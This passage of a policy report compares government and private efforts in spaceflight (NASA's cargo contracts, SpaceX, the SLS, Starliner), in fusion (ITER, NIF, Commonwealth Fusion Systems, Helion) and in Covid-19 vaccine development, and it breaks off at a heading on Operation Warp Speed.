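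*An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*, by the NASA cost analyst Edgar Zapata, puts SpaceX's own investment at $454 million and Orbital's at $590 million, more than NASA paid either company under COTS. But the $1.25 billion included $466 million towards future deliveries. If the companies used some of that for development, taxpayers carried more of the risk than the official split suggests.

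Zapata also compared the cost per kilogram of delivering cargo to the station, in 2017 dollars and counting failed flights. NASA paid about $89,000 with SpaceX and $135,000 with Orbital, against an estimated $272,000 with the Shuttle. NASA needed to deliver supplies, and the Shuttle was poorly suited to that because it could also carry a crew and large pieces of the station.

### What Falcon 9 would have cost NASA

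Advocates of commercial space often say that NASA would have spent up to ten times as much as SpaceX to develop Falcon 9. The claim comes from a cost model that NASA and the Air Force used to plan new rockets. Analysts enter the weight and technical features of each part and choose settings for how the project will run, such as the amount of government oversight and the efficiency of the team. The model then estimates the cost from past projects.

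NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives two sets of results. The analysts based the first set on a description from SpaceX. They then visited the company and found that the rocket drew more on Falcon 1 and used more off-the-shelf equipment than they had assumed, and that some weights were in the wrong categories. The table compares their estimates with what SpaceX spent, which NASA verified.

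| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| First estimate, NASA's usual methods | 3,977 |
| First estimate, a more commercial approach | 1,695 |
| Revised estimate, cost-plus contract | 1,383 |
| Revised estimate, fixed-price contract | 443 |
| SpaceX's spending on Falcon 9 | about 300 |
| SpaceX's spending on Falcon 9 and Falcon 1 together | about 390 |

The tenfold saving compares the top and bottom rows. With the corrected description, the cost-plus estimate is about 3.5 times what SpaceX spent on both rockets. That estimate also includes $483 million for the contractor's fee, programme support and unexpected problems, which the fixed-price estimate leaves out. Without these items, it falls to $900 million, about twice the fixed-price figure. The remaining difference comes from the settings the analysts chose.

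NASA had little evidence for those settings. According to a separate NASA presentation, the model's database had no commercial projects. NASA also knew SpaceX's actual cost before it revised the estimates, so the close match with the fixed-price figure only weakly confirms the model. The actual cost is better evidence, because SpaceX developed two rockets for about $390 million, while even the lower estimates for NASA's usual methods were several times higher. For Falcon 9, that sum covered only the first version, which could not land. Musk later said that making the booster reusable had cost about $1 billion more.

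SpaceX told NASA that its costs were low because it had a small workforce, kept few facilities idle, and made most parts itself. It estimated that each dollar of work would cost $3 to $5 if subcontracted, because of the subcontractor's overheads and profit. Lindenmoyer and colleagues observed that SpaceX's engineers questioned expensive requirements and built and tested early versions, while NASA's traditional contractors relied more on analysis before a single test.

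### Engineers and knowledge from NASA

SpaceX also drew on decades of public research. Dragon's heat shield is made from a version of a material NASA invented, and NASA engineers helped the company adapt it. Many Falcon flights launch from a Florida pad NASA built for Apollo. William Gerstenmaier, the NASA official who had picked the manager of COTS, went to work for SpaceX in 2020. Kathy Lueders, who had run NASA's programme for commercial astronaut flights, followed in 2023.

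Casey Handmer, a physicist who used to work at a NASA laboratory, argues that engineers who move between NASA, SpaceX and other companies seem ten times as productive at SpaceX, though this is an impression rather than a measurement. If he is even partly right, NASA could not have closed the productivity gap with better pay alone, because the same people achieved less under its procedures. In 2025, nearly 4,000 NASA employees, about a fifth of the workforce, left or agreed to leave after the government offered early retirement and paid resignation.

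### The rocket that Congress ordered

While SpaceX was developing Falcon 9, Congress ordered NASA to build a much larger rocket by its traditional methods. A 2010 law set the minimum lifting power of the Space Launch System (SLS), required NASA to use existing Shuttle contracts and parts where it could, and set a target date of the end of 2016. These terms protected jobs in the districts that had built the Shuttle, and they prevented NASA from holding an open contest for the cheapest way to reach the Moon. The SLS first flew, without a crew, in November 2022.

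In 2021 NASA's inspector general estimated that each of the first four launches would cost $4.1 billion. The rocket accounted for $2.2 billion of this, the Orion crew capsule and its European-built service module for $1.3 billion, and ground systems for about $570 million. These figures exclude development costs. Orion accounts for almost three-quarters of the nearly $4.7 billion in accumulated overruns on NASA's major projects, according to a 2026 federal review that NASA Watch (2026) excerpted.

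In February 2026 NASA dropped its plans for a more powerful SLS and for a small space station near the Moon. The NASA Office of Inspector General then examined four of the abandoned or repurposed systems. The table uses figures from its *Interim Memorandum, NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026). The last column shows when the auditors thought each system would have been ready for delivery.

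| System and contractor | First contract value ($ million) | Value when NASA stopped work ($ million) | First delivery date | Projected delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper stage for the SLS (Boeing) | 962 | almost 2,000 | March 2021 | November 2028 |
| Adapter for carrying extra cargo (Dynetics) | 131 | 353 | August 2021 | May 2030 |
| Mobile launch tower (Bechtel) | 383 | almost 1,600 | March 2023 | December 2026 |
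| Living module for the lunar station (Northrop Grumman) | 1,300 | 1,900 | May 2025 | July 2031 |

Together, the four contracts grew from $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion. All were cost-plus by the end, so NASA had to cover the overruns. It could put pressure on a contractor mainly by withholding part of its fee, and the auditors had earlier questioned nearly $6 million in fees that Bechtel received despite poor work.

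NASA was partly responsible, along with its contractors. In 2015 Congress told NASA to develop the upper stage. Three years later NASA gave that work lower priority so that it could finish the rocket's main stage, and by December 2019 it had spent more than half of the upper stage's original budget. NASA also ordered the launch tower before the upper stage's design was settled, although the tower was mainly for that stage. NASA told the auditors that their projections were based on an outdated plan, and promised to settle requirements earlier and use more fixed-price contracts.

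A fixed price would not always have helped. Northrop Grumman accepted one for the living module in 2021, but NASA was still changing the requirements and had set a date that, by its own analyses, the project had less than a 1% chance of meeting. In 2024 NASA switched the contract to cost-plus because a fixed price had proved difficult to manage on a development project.

### What the companies have failed to do

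The SLS has nonetheless sent astronauts to the Moon, which no private rocket has done. In April 2026 it launched four on Artemis II, the first crewed flight there since 1972. Starship, the giant rocket that SpaceX hopes will replace Falcon 9 and eventually reach Mars, had not entered orbit by then.

Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its fourteenth test flight, but an engine shut down early and the mission was cut short (Xinhua, *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test, booster fails to return*, 2026). On the next flight, in November, it released 26 Starlink satellites and circled the Earth for most of a day. The launch tower then caught the returning spacecraft in its mechanical arms for the first time (Aviation Week, *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch*, 2026). SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too, but it came down in the Gulf of Mexico. Starship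 still could not carry astronauts, and it had not yet refueled from another Starship in orbit, which it must do to land people on the Moon.

SpaceX had once promised such a rocket much sooner. In an undated SpaceNews article, written while NASA was considering its options for a heavy rocket, the company offered to build one within five years that could lift 150 tonnes to orbit, for a fixed price of at most $2.5 billion. By May 2023 it had spent more than $3 billion on Starship and its Texas launch site, according to its statement in court, and Starship had not reached orbit. The offer is therefore poor evidence of what NASA would have saved by cancelling the SLS.

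NASA is also paying SpaceX and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, fixed prices to develop Moon landers. By March 2026 the value of SpaceX's contract had grown by 6% and Blue Origin's by less than 1%, according to New Space Economy's account of an inspector general's audit. The fixed prices protected NASA's budget but did not keep either lander on schedule. The Journal of Space Commerce reports that SpaceX had privately told NASA by autumn 2025 that its lander would not be ready for a crewed landing in June 2027.

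Boeing's experience was worse. In 2014 NASA gave Boeing and SpaceX fixed-price contracts to carry astronauts to the space station, worth up to $4.2 billion for Boeing and $2.6 billion for SpaceX. SpaceX flew its first crew in May 2020. Boeing's Starliner capsule did not carry anyone until June 2024, when its thrusters failed on the way to the station. NASA decided to bring the two astronauts home on a SpaceX capsule (Rose, 2024, *Boeing faces hard questions about Starliner and its future in space*). Their stay, planned for about eight days, lasted nine months.

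Boeing has had to cover more than $2 billion of losses on Starliner, so the fixed-price contract did shift the cost of failure to the company. But NASA wanted two ways to reach the station and got only one. Ars Technica's *A "disaster waiting to happen"?* (2026) reported in July that Boeing had still not completed a successful test flight with a crew. Boeing failed with the same type of contract, from the same agency and for the same goal, so a fixed price alone cannot explain SpaceX's success.

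Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded during an engine test at Cape Canaveral on 28 May 2026. Nobody was hurt, but the blast badly damaged the launch pad. NASA wanted to move Blue Origin's Moon landers to another rocket, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA head urges new launcher for Blue Origin's moon landers* (2026), but had almost no alternatives. The landers fit New Glenn's 7-metre-wide nose cone, but the nose cone of SpaceX's Falcon Heavy is 5.2 metres wide. SpaceX's pads also lacked equipment for the landers' hydrogen fuel.

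### NASA's dependence on SpaceX

NASA had intended to become one of many customers and to choose between several suppliers. It did become one of many customers, but its only American supplier for astronaut flights is SpaceX, whose Dragon is the only US spacecraft that can take crews to the space station. Dragon flies on Falcon 9, which SpaceX plans to retire. Dominik (2026) reported in *A New Era for Space Launch?* that the company no longer takes bookings for Falcon 9 flights after the end of 2028.

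In September 2026 NASA ordered three more Dragon flights to the International Space Station. NPR calculated that at one flight every six months, they will last only through 2028, while the station is due to operate until 2030. NASA could order more, but SpaceX would have to keep Falcon 9 in service to launch them. NASA's other choices are Starliner, Russian capsules, or Starship, which is not yet safe for people.

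NASA can't count on its money to change SpaceX's priorities. A NASA contract rescued the company in 2008, but in the first nine months of 2026 SpaceX earned about $2.1 billion from all its launch customers together, about a sixth of the $12.8 billion it earned from Starlink, its internet service. SpaceX has good commercial reasons to put its engineers on Starship, which can carry larger Starlink satellites, whatever happens to the station.

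Satellite operators face the same problem. In *I booked the first used Falcon 9 booster*, Martin Halliwell (2026) asks where they will go once the rocket retires. Yet NASA may soon rely on SpaceX even more. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Knocks Boeing From Dominant Role in NASA Moon Mission* (2026) reports that the agency was considering using Starship to propel astronauts to lunar orbit instead of the SLS, its earlier choice. That would probably save money, but NASA would stop using the only rocket that has sent people to the Moon this century.

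### China's state launch industry

State ownership alone does not seem to make rocket programmes slow, since China's has not fallen behind. The state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation builds the Long March rockets and carries out most of the country's launches. China launched more rockets than any other country in 2018, and about six times as many in 2025 as in 2010. It also has a crewed space station, and in 2024 it brought back the first samples from the far side of the Moon. Former NASA officials warn in Scientific American's *NASA's Moon Race Looks like a Losing Bet* that China may land astronauts on the Moon before the United States returns.

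China's record in space is strong evidence that a state organisation can launch often and carry out very difficult missions, but weaker evidence that one could beat SpaceX for customers. Since the late 1990s, American export rules have kept satellites with American parts off Chinese rockets, so Long March has rarely had to compete with Falcon 9 on price. The Chinese government also gives Long March a steady supply of satellites to launch.

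China has been slower than SpaceX to reuse its rockets. In December 2025, ten years after SpaceX's first booster landing, two Chinese rockets with reusable boosters reached orbit for the first time. The state group built one, and LandSpace, a private company, built the other. Both boosters crashed while trying to land, so at that point private ownership had given LandSpace no advantage over the state in landing boosters. But the Chinese government also relies on private companies. It opened the industry to private investors in 2014, and in 2023 LandSpace became the first organisation, public or private, to reach orbit with a rocket that burns methane, the fuel Starship uses.

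## Public fusion projects against private fusion companies

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as happens in the sun. Governments have studied it as a source of electricity since the 1950s, but no one has yet built a fusion machine that generates more electricity than it consumes. The largest public project is ITER, an experimental reactor that 33 countries are building in southern France. Dozens of companies now hope to sell fusion power before ITER runs on its full fuel mix. The genome and rocket contests produced clear results, but both sides in fusion are still well short of the goal and can be compared mainly on what they promise.

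### What fusion needs

The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide very fast, which takes temperatures above 100 million °C. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons. The plasma also has to be dense enough for frequent collisions and hold its heat. Physicists measure how well it holds heat by the energy confinement time, which is the heat in the plasma divided by the rate at which it leaks out.

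Physicists multiply these three quantities because more of one can make up for less of another. A deuterium-tritium plasma keeps itself hot when the product reaches about 3 × 10^21, with density in particles per cubic metre, temperature in kiloelectronvolts (one is about 11.6 million °C) and time in seconds. A tokamak, the ring-shaped type of machine that ITER will be, uses magnets to hold a plasma about 250,000 times thinner than air. With 10^20 particles per cubic metre at 15 kiloelectronvolts, the plasma must keep its heat for 2 seconds. Laser machines crush a pellet of fuel to perhaps 10^11 times that density, so the fuel must keep its heat for only 20 trillionths of a second.

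### Gain in the fuel and at the wall plug

Gain, or Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put in, so it depends on where the input is measured. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at a US government laboratory in California, fires 192 laser beams at a small capsule of fuel. On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15, a target gain of 1.5. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the wall-plug gain was about 0.01. In April 2025 NIF produced 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 delivered to the target, which raised the target gain to 4.1 and the wall-plug gain to about 0.03.

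A power plant would also lose energy when turning heat into electricity, because a steam turbine converts only roughly 40% of heat. NIF's lasers deliver only about 0.7% of the electricity they draw, so the target gain would have to be 1 ÷ (0.007 × 0.4), or about 360, just to power the lasers. If the lasers were 15% efficient, a gain of about 17 would be enough. The US government didn't need efficient lasers for NIF because it built the facility mainly for nuclear weapons research, but a company that wants to sell electricity does need them.

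NIF is still the only machine to have passed a gain of 1. Shankland (2026) acknowledges this in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, on the blog of Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), the richest fusion company. Among tokamaks, the European machine JET came closest with deuterium-tritium fuel. In 1997 it produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating, a gain of 0.67.

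### How ITER's members build it

ITER should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10, for several minutes at a time, but it will not generate electricity. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the ITER agreement in 2006. The EU covers about 45% of the construction cost and the other members about 9% each.

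The members contribute mostly parts instead of cash. Each has an agency that orders parts from its own industry and ships them to France, where the central ITER Organization assembles them. The members wanted their own firms to learn how to make reactor parts, so they divided the work on even single components. Six members made superconducting cable for the same set of magnets. The vacuum vessel, a ring-shaped steel chamber around the plasma, has nine sectors, of which South Korea made four and Europe five. The last European sector was finished only in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026).

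Each part has an agreed value in ITER's accounts, and the member that makes it earns that much credit whatever the part costs. If a magnet counts for 100 units and costs 250, the member covers the other 150. This protects members from one another's overruns, but it also means that nobody can say exactly what ITER costs. In 2018 the US Department of Energy estimated the cost at $65 billion. The ITER Organization, whose own figure was about $22 billion, disputed that estimate.

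The members' council tries to reach consensus and needs unanimity for the biggest decisions, such as changing the overall cost or appointing the director-general. The director-general can't give orders to the national agencies, which answer to their own governments. After an outside review in 2013 criticised the project's management and slow decisions, the members gave the next director-general a reserve fund for design changes and a joint board with the agencies.

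A project also cannot easily drop a partner that has promised essential parts. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia still has a role in ITER despite EU sanctions. In November 2022, months after launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia shipped one of the reactor's large ring-shaped magnets to France.

### Why ITER is late

ITER's members first planned to produce a plasma in 2016. They moved the date to 2019 and then to 2025, with deuterium-tritium fuel to follow in 2035. In 2022, during assembly of the vessel, engineers found two serious faults. The edges of some sectors did not match the design closely enough for automatic welding. Corrosion had also cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shield, which keeps heat away from the cold magnets. The French nuclear regulator had already withheld permission to weld the sectors together. In 2023 ITER removed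 the only module it had installed for repair.

A company could have made the same mistakes, but one that makes its own vessel can change the welding plan and the next sector on the same day. ITER had to coordinate with suppliers on two continents and settle who would pay to repair parts that members had already handed over.

ITER plans to begin research in 2034, bring its magnets to full energy in 2036, and start deuterium-tritium operation in 2039, under the schedule it presented in July 2024. The new plan added about €5 billion to the cost. In October 2025, the European Court of Auditors warned that Europe's contribution alone had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power*).

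Assembly has gone better since then. By July 2026 ITER had installed six of the nine modules, almost six months ahead of the new schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). It installed the seventh in late November, and the last two should follow by mid-2027 (Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026)).

### Commonwealth Fusion Systems bets on stronger magnets

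ITER's designers settled the main features of the machine around 2001, and chose magnets made from superconductors that stop working in very strong magnetic fields. Manufacturers later learned to make long lengths of tape from high-temperature superconductors, which tolerate much stronger fields. ITER could not switch, because its members had already divided up the work on the older magnets. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spun out in 2018, used the new tape from the start.

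For tokamaks with the same shape and the same ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field. CFS is building a tokamak called SPARC with a field of up to 12.2 tesla in the plasma, compared with ITER's 5.3. In principle, that allows (12.2 ÷ 5.3)^4, or about 28, times as much power per cubic metre. CFS needs only part of this increase, because SPARC should produce 50 to 100 megawatts from a plasma with about a fortieth of ITER's volume, or four to eight times ITER's power per cubic metre. CFS predicts a gain, the ratio of fusion power to the heating power put into the plasma, above 10.

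The main doubt was about the magnets, and CFS has largely removed it. In 2021 a full-scale test magnet containing about 270 kilometres of tape reached 20 tesla at the coil, and the company raised $1.8 billion soon afterwards. A second type of magnet passed its test in 2024. Shankland writes that by August 2026 CFS had tested 13 of the 18 magnets needed for SPARC's main ring and found them almost identical. Competitors accept the result, and *Overview of the Helios Design*, a 2025 plan for a different kind of fusion plant, treats 20.1 tesla as a field that large magnets have already achieved.

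CFS has raised $4 billion in all, about 30% of the money that has ever gone into fusion companies, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*. CFS plans a 400-megawatt power plant in Virginia, called ARC, for the early 2030s.

SPARC is running late too. In 2021 the company expected to operate it in 2025. By August 2025 it was about 65% complete and due to start in 2026, according to Particle.news' machine-written summary *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises $863 Million From Google, Nvidia and Others*. A year later it was about 80% complete, and construction was due to end in early to mid 2027, according to Fusion Energy Base's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises $1 billion*. At that pace of 15 percentage points a year, construction would finish near the end of 2027, although such percentages are rough and the last stages of assembly may go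 faster or slower than the rest.

### Helion bets on recovering its energy

Helion, near Seattle, fires two rings of plasma at each other and squeezes the merged plasma with pulsed magnets. As the plasma expands, it pushes back on the magnetic field and drives a current in the coils. Helion wants to generate electricity this way, without a steam turbine.

The attraction is that a machine that recovers most of its energy can manage with little fusion. Suppose each pulse puts energy *E* into the plasma, fusion adds *Q* × *E*, and the coils recover a fraction *r* of the total. The machine breaks even when *r*(1 + *Q*) = 1. If it recovers 95%, it needs a gain of only about 0.05. At 80% it needs 0.25, and at 40%, a typical figure for a steam turbine, it needs 1.5. (This is generous to Helion because it assumes that all the fusion energy stays in the plasma, while some escapes as neutrons.)

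Whether the method can work is in dispute. *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) describes two critical papers from that year. The French physicist Timothée Nicolas found that a machine like Polaris, Helion's current prototype, probably would not produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Karl Lackner, a German physicist, doubted that the nuclei in the plasma could stay much hotter than the electrons, which matters because hot electrons radiate energy away. Helion replies that it can recover energy much more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and before the nuclei cool. Outsiders have found this harder to check than CFS's magnets, because Helion generally shares less of its research than its competitors do.

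Helion's Polaris was the first privately funded machine to run on deuterium-tritium fuel, and its plasma passed 150 million °C, according to Helion (2026). But temperature is only one of the three quantities that matter. Helion originally said Polaris would demonstrate net electricity, meaning it would produce more than it consumes, as soon as 2024. It has since changed the goal to demonstrating "electricity from fusion", which a machine could do while consuming far more than it produces.

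Helion also promised Microsoft at least 50 megawatts by 2028 from Orion, a power plant now under construction in Washington state. In the summer of 2026, one of Helion's directors told a conference that "in no universe" would Orion reach full power in 2028. The contract only requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of that year, and it is unclear whether that includes supplying any electricity. Helion now aims for full power by the end of 2030, according to Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026). Even so, investors have given Helion about $1.5 billion and valued it at $15.5 billion in June 2026.

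### Promises and results

| Project | Main funder | Early promise | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIF | US government | Gain above 1 by 2012 | Gain of 1.5 in 2022 and 4.1 in 2025 |
| ITER | Seven members | First plasma in 2016 | Seven of nine vessel modules in place; research to begin in 2034 |
| SPARC | CFS's investors | Operation in 2025 | About 80% built in summer 2026; first plasma due in 2027 |
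| Polaris | Helion's investors | Net electricity in 2024 | Over 150 million °C; no net electricity announced |
| Orion | Helion's investors | At least 50 megawatts by 2028 | Under construction; full power due by the end of 2030 |

Every project in the table missed its early target date. ITER's 18-year delay is by far the longest, but the companies are younger and have had less time to fall behind.

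### Have the companies overtaken the public projects?

Private companies have not outperformed public projects in fusion itself. No company has announced a gain above 1. In 2022 the British company Tokamak Energy reported a product of density, temperature and confinement time of about 6 × 10^18, then the highest of any private company. The Japanese public tokamak JT-60U had reached 1.5 × 10^21, about 250 times as high, in the 1990s.

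Private fusion companies lead in raising new money. They raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, according to *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*, a World Nuclear News summary of an industry association's survey of 56 firms. The US government spends about $800 million a year on its main fusion research programme. But the $14.24 billion that companies have raised over six years is about half of what Europe alone expects to pay for ITER.

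CFS is also likely to reach a gain of 1 before ITER does. Even if SPARC got there five years later than planned, it would do so well before ITER starts using deuterium-tritium fuel in 2039. ITER would still be useful, because its pulses will last minutes, compared with about ten seconds for SPARC. It is also due to test ways of breeding tritium, which is so scarce in nature that a power plant would have to make its own. In the same survey, 71% of the companies expected a fusion plant to supply the grid by the 2030s, but they were trying to raise money when they answered.

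ITER may be slow because of how its members share the work, not because governments pay for it. China, an ITER member, also has a large programme of its own. In January 2025 its EAST tokamak held a hot plasma for 1,066 seconds, then a record. In 2023 work began in Hefei on BEST, a compact tokamak meant to exceed a gain of 1. It is due to be finished in 2027, the same year as SPARC. In 2024 a US energy official estimated that China was spending $1.5 billion a year on fusion, nearly twice the American budget. In 2025 Chinese state companies put about $2 billion into a new national fusion company.

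One government can choose a site and a supplier without asking six partners. But BEST's schedule, like those of CFS and Helion, is still a plan, and until BEST runs, it isn't evidence that a single state builds reactors faster than a company. China also has private fusion companies, including Energy Singularity, which built a small tokamak with high-temperature superconducting magnets in 2024.

### Public physics and publicly trained staff

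CFS grew out of Alcator C-Mod, a small tokamak with strong magnets that MIT ran with US government money. On its last day of operation, 30 September 2016, the team set a world record for plasma pressure. Graziano (2026), in *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power*, credits this work with helping to set the company's direction. The government had decided to close C-Mod while ITER was taking a growing share of the US fusion budget. Several of the MIT researchers then founded CFS, so ITER's rising cost helped free people to build its strongest rival.

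Other companies have similar origins. Researchers from Britain's public fusion laboratory at Culham founded Tokamak Energy in 2009, and Proxima Fusion was spun out of Germany's Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics in 2023. Annie Kritcher, who led the design of NIF's successful 2022 experiment, co-founded Inertia Enterprises, which raised $450 million in the year to July 2026. She kept her post at NIF's laboratory, so the public side did not lose her entirely.

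This is good evidence about founders but weak evidence about the wider workforce. CFS has more than 1,000 employees, and many of them are manufacturing staff who may have learned their skills outside fusion laboratories. Not all of the leaders are fusion scientists either. Eric Lander, who ran one of the main public laboratories in the Human Genome Project, became the first chief executive of Pacific Fusion. Its investors committed $900 million in 2024 but release the money only as the company reaches agreed milestones.

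How much the companies depend on public physics varies with their designs. Mumgaard (2025), the head of CFS, divides what the company will learn from SPARC into areas where physicists already expect a particular answer, such as how well the plasma holds its heat, and areas where data are missing or current solutions will not work at ARC's scale, such as getting rid of waste heat. The expected answers come from decades of experiments on public tokamaks. Helion depends less on those experiments because its machine works differently, but this also makes its predictions harder to trust.

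Private research has also helped public fusion projects. IBM scientists discovered the first high-temperature superconductors in 1986, and CFS has supplied magnets made from this type of material to a publicly funded experiment at the University of Wisconsin. In July 2026 the UK Atomic Energy Authority chose CFS as the first foreign partner in its tritium-breeding programme, according to Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme* (2026).

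### Governments start to fund the companies

The US Department of Energy took the idea of milestone contracts from NASA's cargo programme. In 2023 it chose eight fusion companies and offered them a total of $46 million for the first 18 months. A panel of 14 independent experts reviewed the early design of Commonwealth Fusion Systems' power plant, according to the company's *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity*.

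The first round averaged less than $6 million per company, a tiny fraction of NASA's milestone payments to SpaceX. For a firm with $4 billion, the experts' approval is probably worth more than the payment, because it helps investors who cannot judge the physics. NASA also followed its milestones with a large delivery contract, but no government has yet promised to buy fusion electricity on that scale. The first customers are companies such as Microsoft and Google.

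The companies want more government help. Helion's chief executive has asked Congress to extend a tax credit for clean manufacturing and to build on the law that subsidises American chip factories, because Helion's machines need many high-voltage semiconductor switches. The industry association wants governments to work on shared problems such as developing materials that can withstand neutrons.

Britain is still trying to build a reactor itself. In November 2026 its agency UK Fusion Energy invited bids for £138 million of work on STEP, a prototype power plant, including the fuel system and whole-plant integration (nuclear-news' *Tenders opened for nuclear fusion programme* (2026)). France announced a ten-year fusion strategy the same month. Feore reports that the European Commission followed on 2 December with a plan that favours no particular technology. The Commission aims to have the rules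 and finance in place for companies to build Europe's first commercial fusion plants by 2034, when ITER is due to begin research.

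## Governments and companies in the making of Covid-19 vaccines

Governments placed large advance orders for Covid-19 vaccines within months of the first cases, before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, something no government has yet done for fusion power. Several Covid-19 vaccines took less than a year to develop, compared with about four years for the previous fastest, the mumps vaccine of the 1960s. The US government relied mainly on companies, while Russia, China and Cuba relied heavily on state laboratories and state-owned firms, so the two approaches can be compared on the same problem in the same year.

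Most of the vaccines train the immune system to recognise the spike, a protein that the coronavirus uses to enter cells. An mRNA vaccine contains a genetic message that makes the body's cells produce the spike for a short time. No company had sold an mRNA vaccine before 2020. A viral vector vaccine delivers a gene for the spike inside a harmless virus. Older methods use the protein itself or killed coronavirus.

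### Who did the work and who paid

The table divides the work into five stages. The antigen is the molecule that the immune system learns to attack, in this case a version of the spike.

| Stage | Moderna | Pfizer and BioNTech | Oxford and AstraZeneca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science | Universities, government laboratories and Moderna, largely with public money | Universities, government laboratories and BioNTech, largely with public money | Oxford, with public and charitable money |
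| Antigen design | US government and university scientists, with Moderna | BioNTech, using a spike design from the same scientists | Oxford |
| Trials | Moderna and NIH, the US medical research agency, mostly with US money | The two companies, with their own money and German support | Oxford, then AstraZeneca, with British, US and company money |
| Manufacturing | Moderna and contractors, partly with US money | The two companies, with German support | AstraZeneca and partners, partly with public money |
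| Purchase | Governments | Governments | Governments |

Much of the basic science was decades old. Scientists in France's public sector made the first mRNA vaccines in 1993, according to *How Did We Get Here*, a review of vaccines and public distrust of them. Pieter Cullis and colleagues in Canada used government money to develop the tiny droplets of fat that protect mRNA on its way into cells. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania found how to alter mRNA so that it no longer set off a violent immune reaction.

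Public funding supported mRNA research, but Katalin Karikó, one of the field's most important scientists, repeatedly failed to win grants. Her university demoted her in 1995. She joined BioNTech, a German company, in 2013 and shared a Nobel Prize with Drew Weissman in 2023.

The antigen design also came from publicly funded work. The spike changes shape when the virus enters a cell, and antibodies against the earlier shape protect better. From 2014 to 2016, Jason McLellan's team at Dartmouth, an American university, worked with the Scripps Research Institute and NIH's infectious disease institute to lock coronavirus spikes in that earlier shape (Dartmouth, 2023). Moderna and BioNTech used the method but Oxford did not, so it was useful but not essential.

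Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome in January 2020, and NIH and Moderna chose the sequence for their vaccine within days. NIH ran the first trial, which began on 16 March. *Analysing the Launch of COVID-19 Vaccine National Rollouts* reports that the final trial had 30,420 participants and found the vaccine 94.1% effective. Moderna had never brought a product to market, but it had worked on mRNA for a decade. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* (Okuyama, 2022) compares Moderna and BioNTech with a Japanese company that failed to produce an mRNA vaccine quickly, and attributes much of the difference to Moderna and BioNTech's years of research and trials on other diseases.

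BioNTech had similar experience but could not run a worldwide trial alone. It partnered with Pfizer in March 2020, and their vaccine was 95% effective in a final trial of about 44,000 people. Britain authorised it on 2 December.

Oxford's Jenner Institute already had a small factory for trial doses and a viral vector made from a chimpanzee virus, which it had tested in people as a vaccine against MERS, a related disease. *mRNA and Adenoviral Vector Vaccine Platforms Utilized in COVID-19 Vaccines* reports that the Wellcome Trust, the charity that had rescued Sulston's genome laboratory, helped set up Oxford's vaccine production. In March 2020 British public funders gave the team £2.6 million for laboratory work, a first trial and preparations to make a million doses, according to *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding*, an account from the funders' side.

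Oxford could not make enough vaccine for the world itself, so it licensed the vaccine to AstraZeneca in April. AstraZeneca promised not to profit from it during the pandemic and divided production among many partners, including the Serum Institute of India. *Manufacturing a chimpanzee adenovirus‐vectored SARS‐CoV‐2 vaccine to meet global needs*, a paper on the production method, has authors from both the university and the company.

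### What the US government spent

The best estimate of US public money for the two mRNA vaccines is in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*. Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023) worked back from the finished vaccines, listing 121 patents behind them and identifying 205 scientists from the patents and published histories. They then found those scientists' papers and the 2,676 NIH grants linked to them. They gave a grant one point if one of the scientists led it, and a second if its title or summary mentioned a key invention or Covid-19. After reading the summaries of the two-point grants, they counted 34 as directly related.

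They added contracts from the Department of Defense and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a US agency that funds medicines for emergencies. The table gives their results in millions of 2022 dollars.

| Agency | Research and development, 1985–2019 | Research and development, January 2020–March 2022 | Doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 116 | 540 | – |
| BARDA | 148 | 1,825 | 21,842 |
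| Department of Defense | 72 | – | 7,368 |
| Total | 337 | 2,366 | 29,210 |

The US government spent about $31.9 billion, 92% of it on doses and only about 1% before the pandemic. The early money mattered out of proportion to its size, because no amount spent in 2020 could have replaced decades of earlier research.

The $337 million figure is also probably much too low. It leaves out 603 grants, worth $5.9 billion, that had a weaker connection to the vaccines, as well as money from other governments, charities and companies. Another study, with a broader search, put NIH's spending on mRNA vaccines before 2020 at $943 million.

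Lalani and colleagues report $10.8 billion for Moderna in their results but more than $18 billion in their discussion. Only the lower figure fits their total, given the $20.4 billion they report for Pfizer and BioNTech.

### Operation Warp Speed

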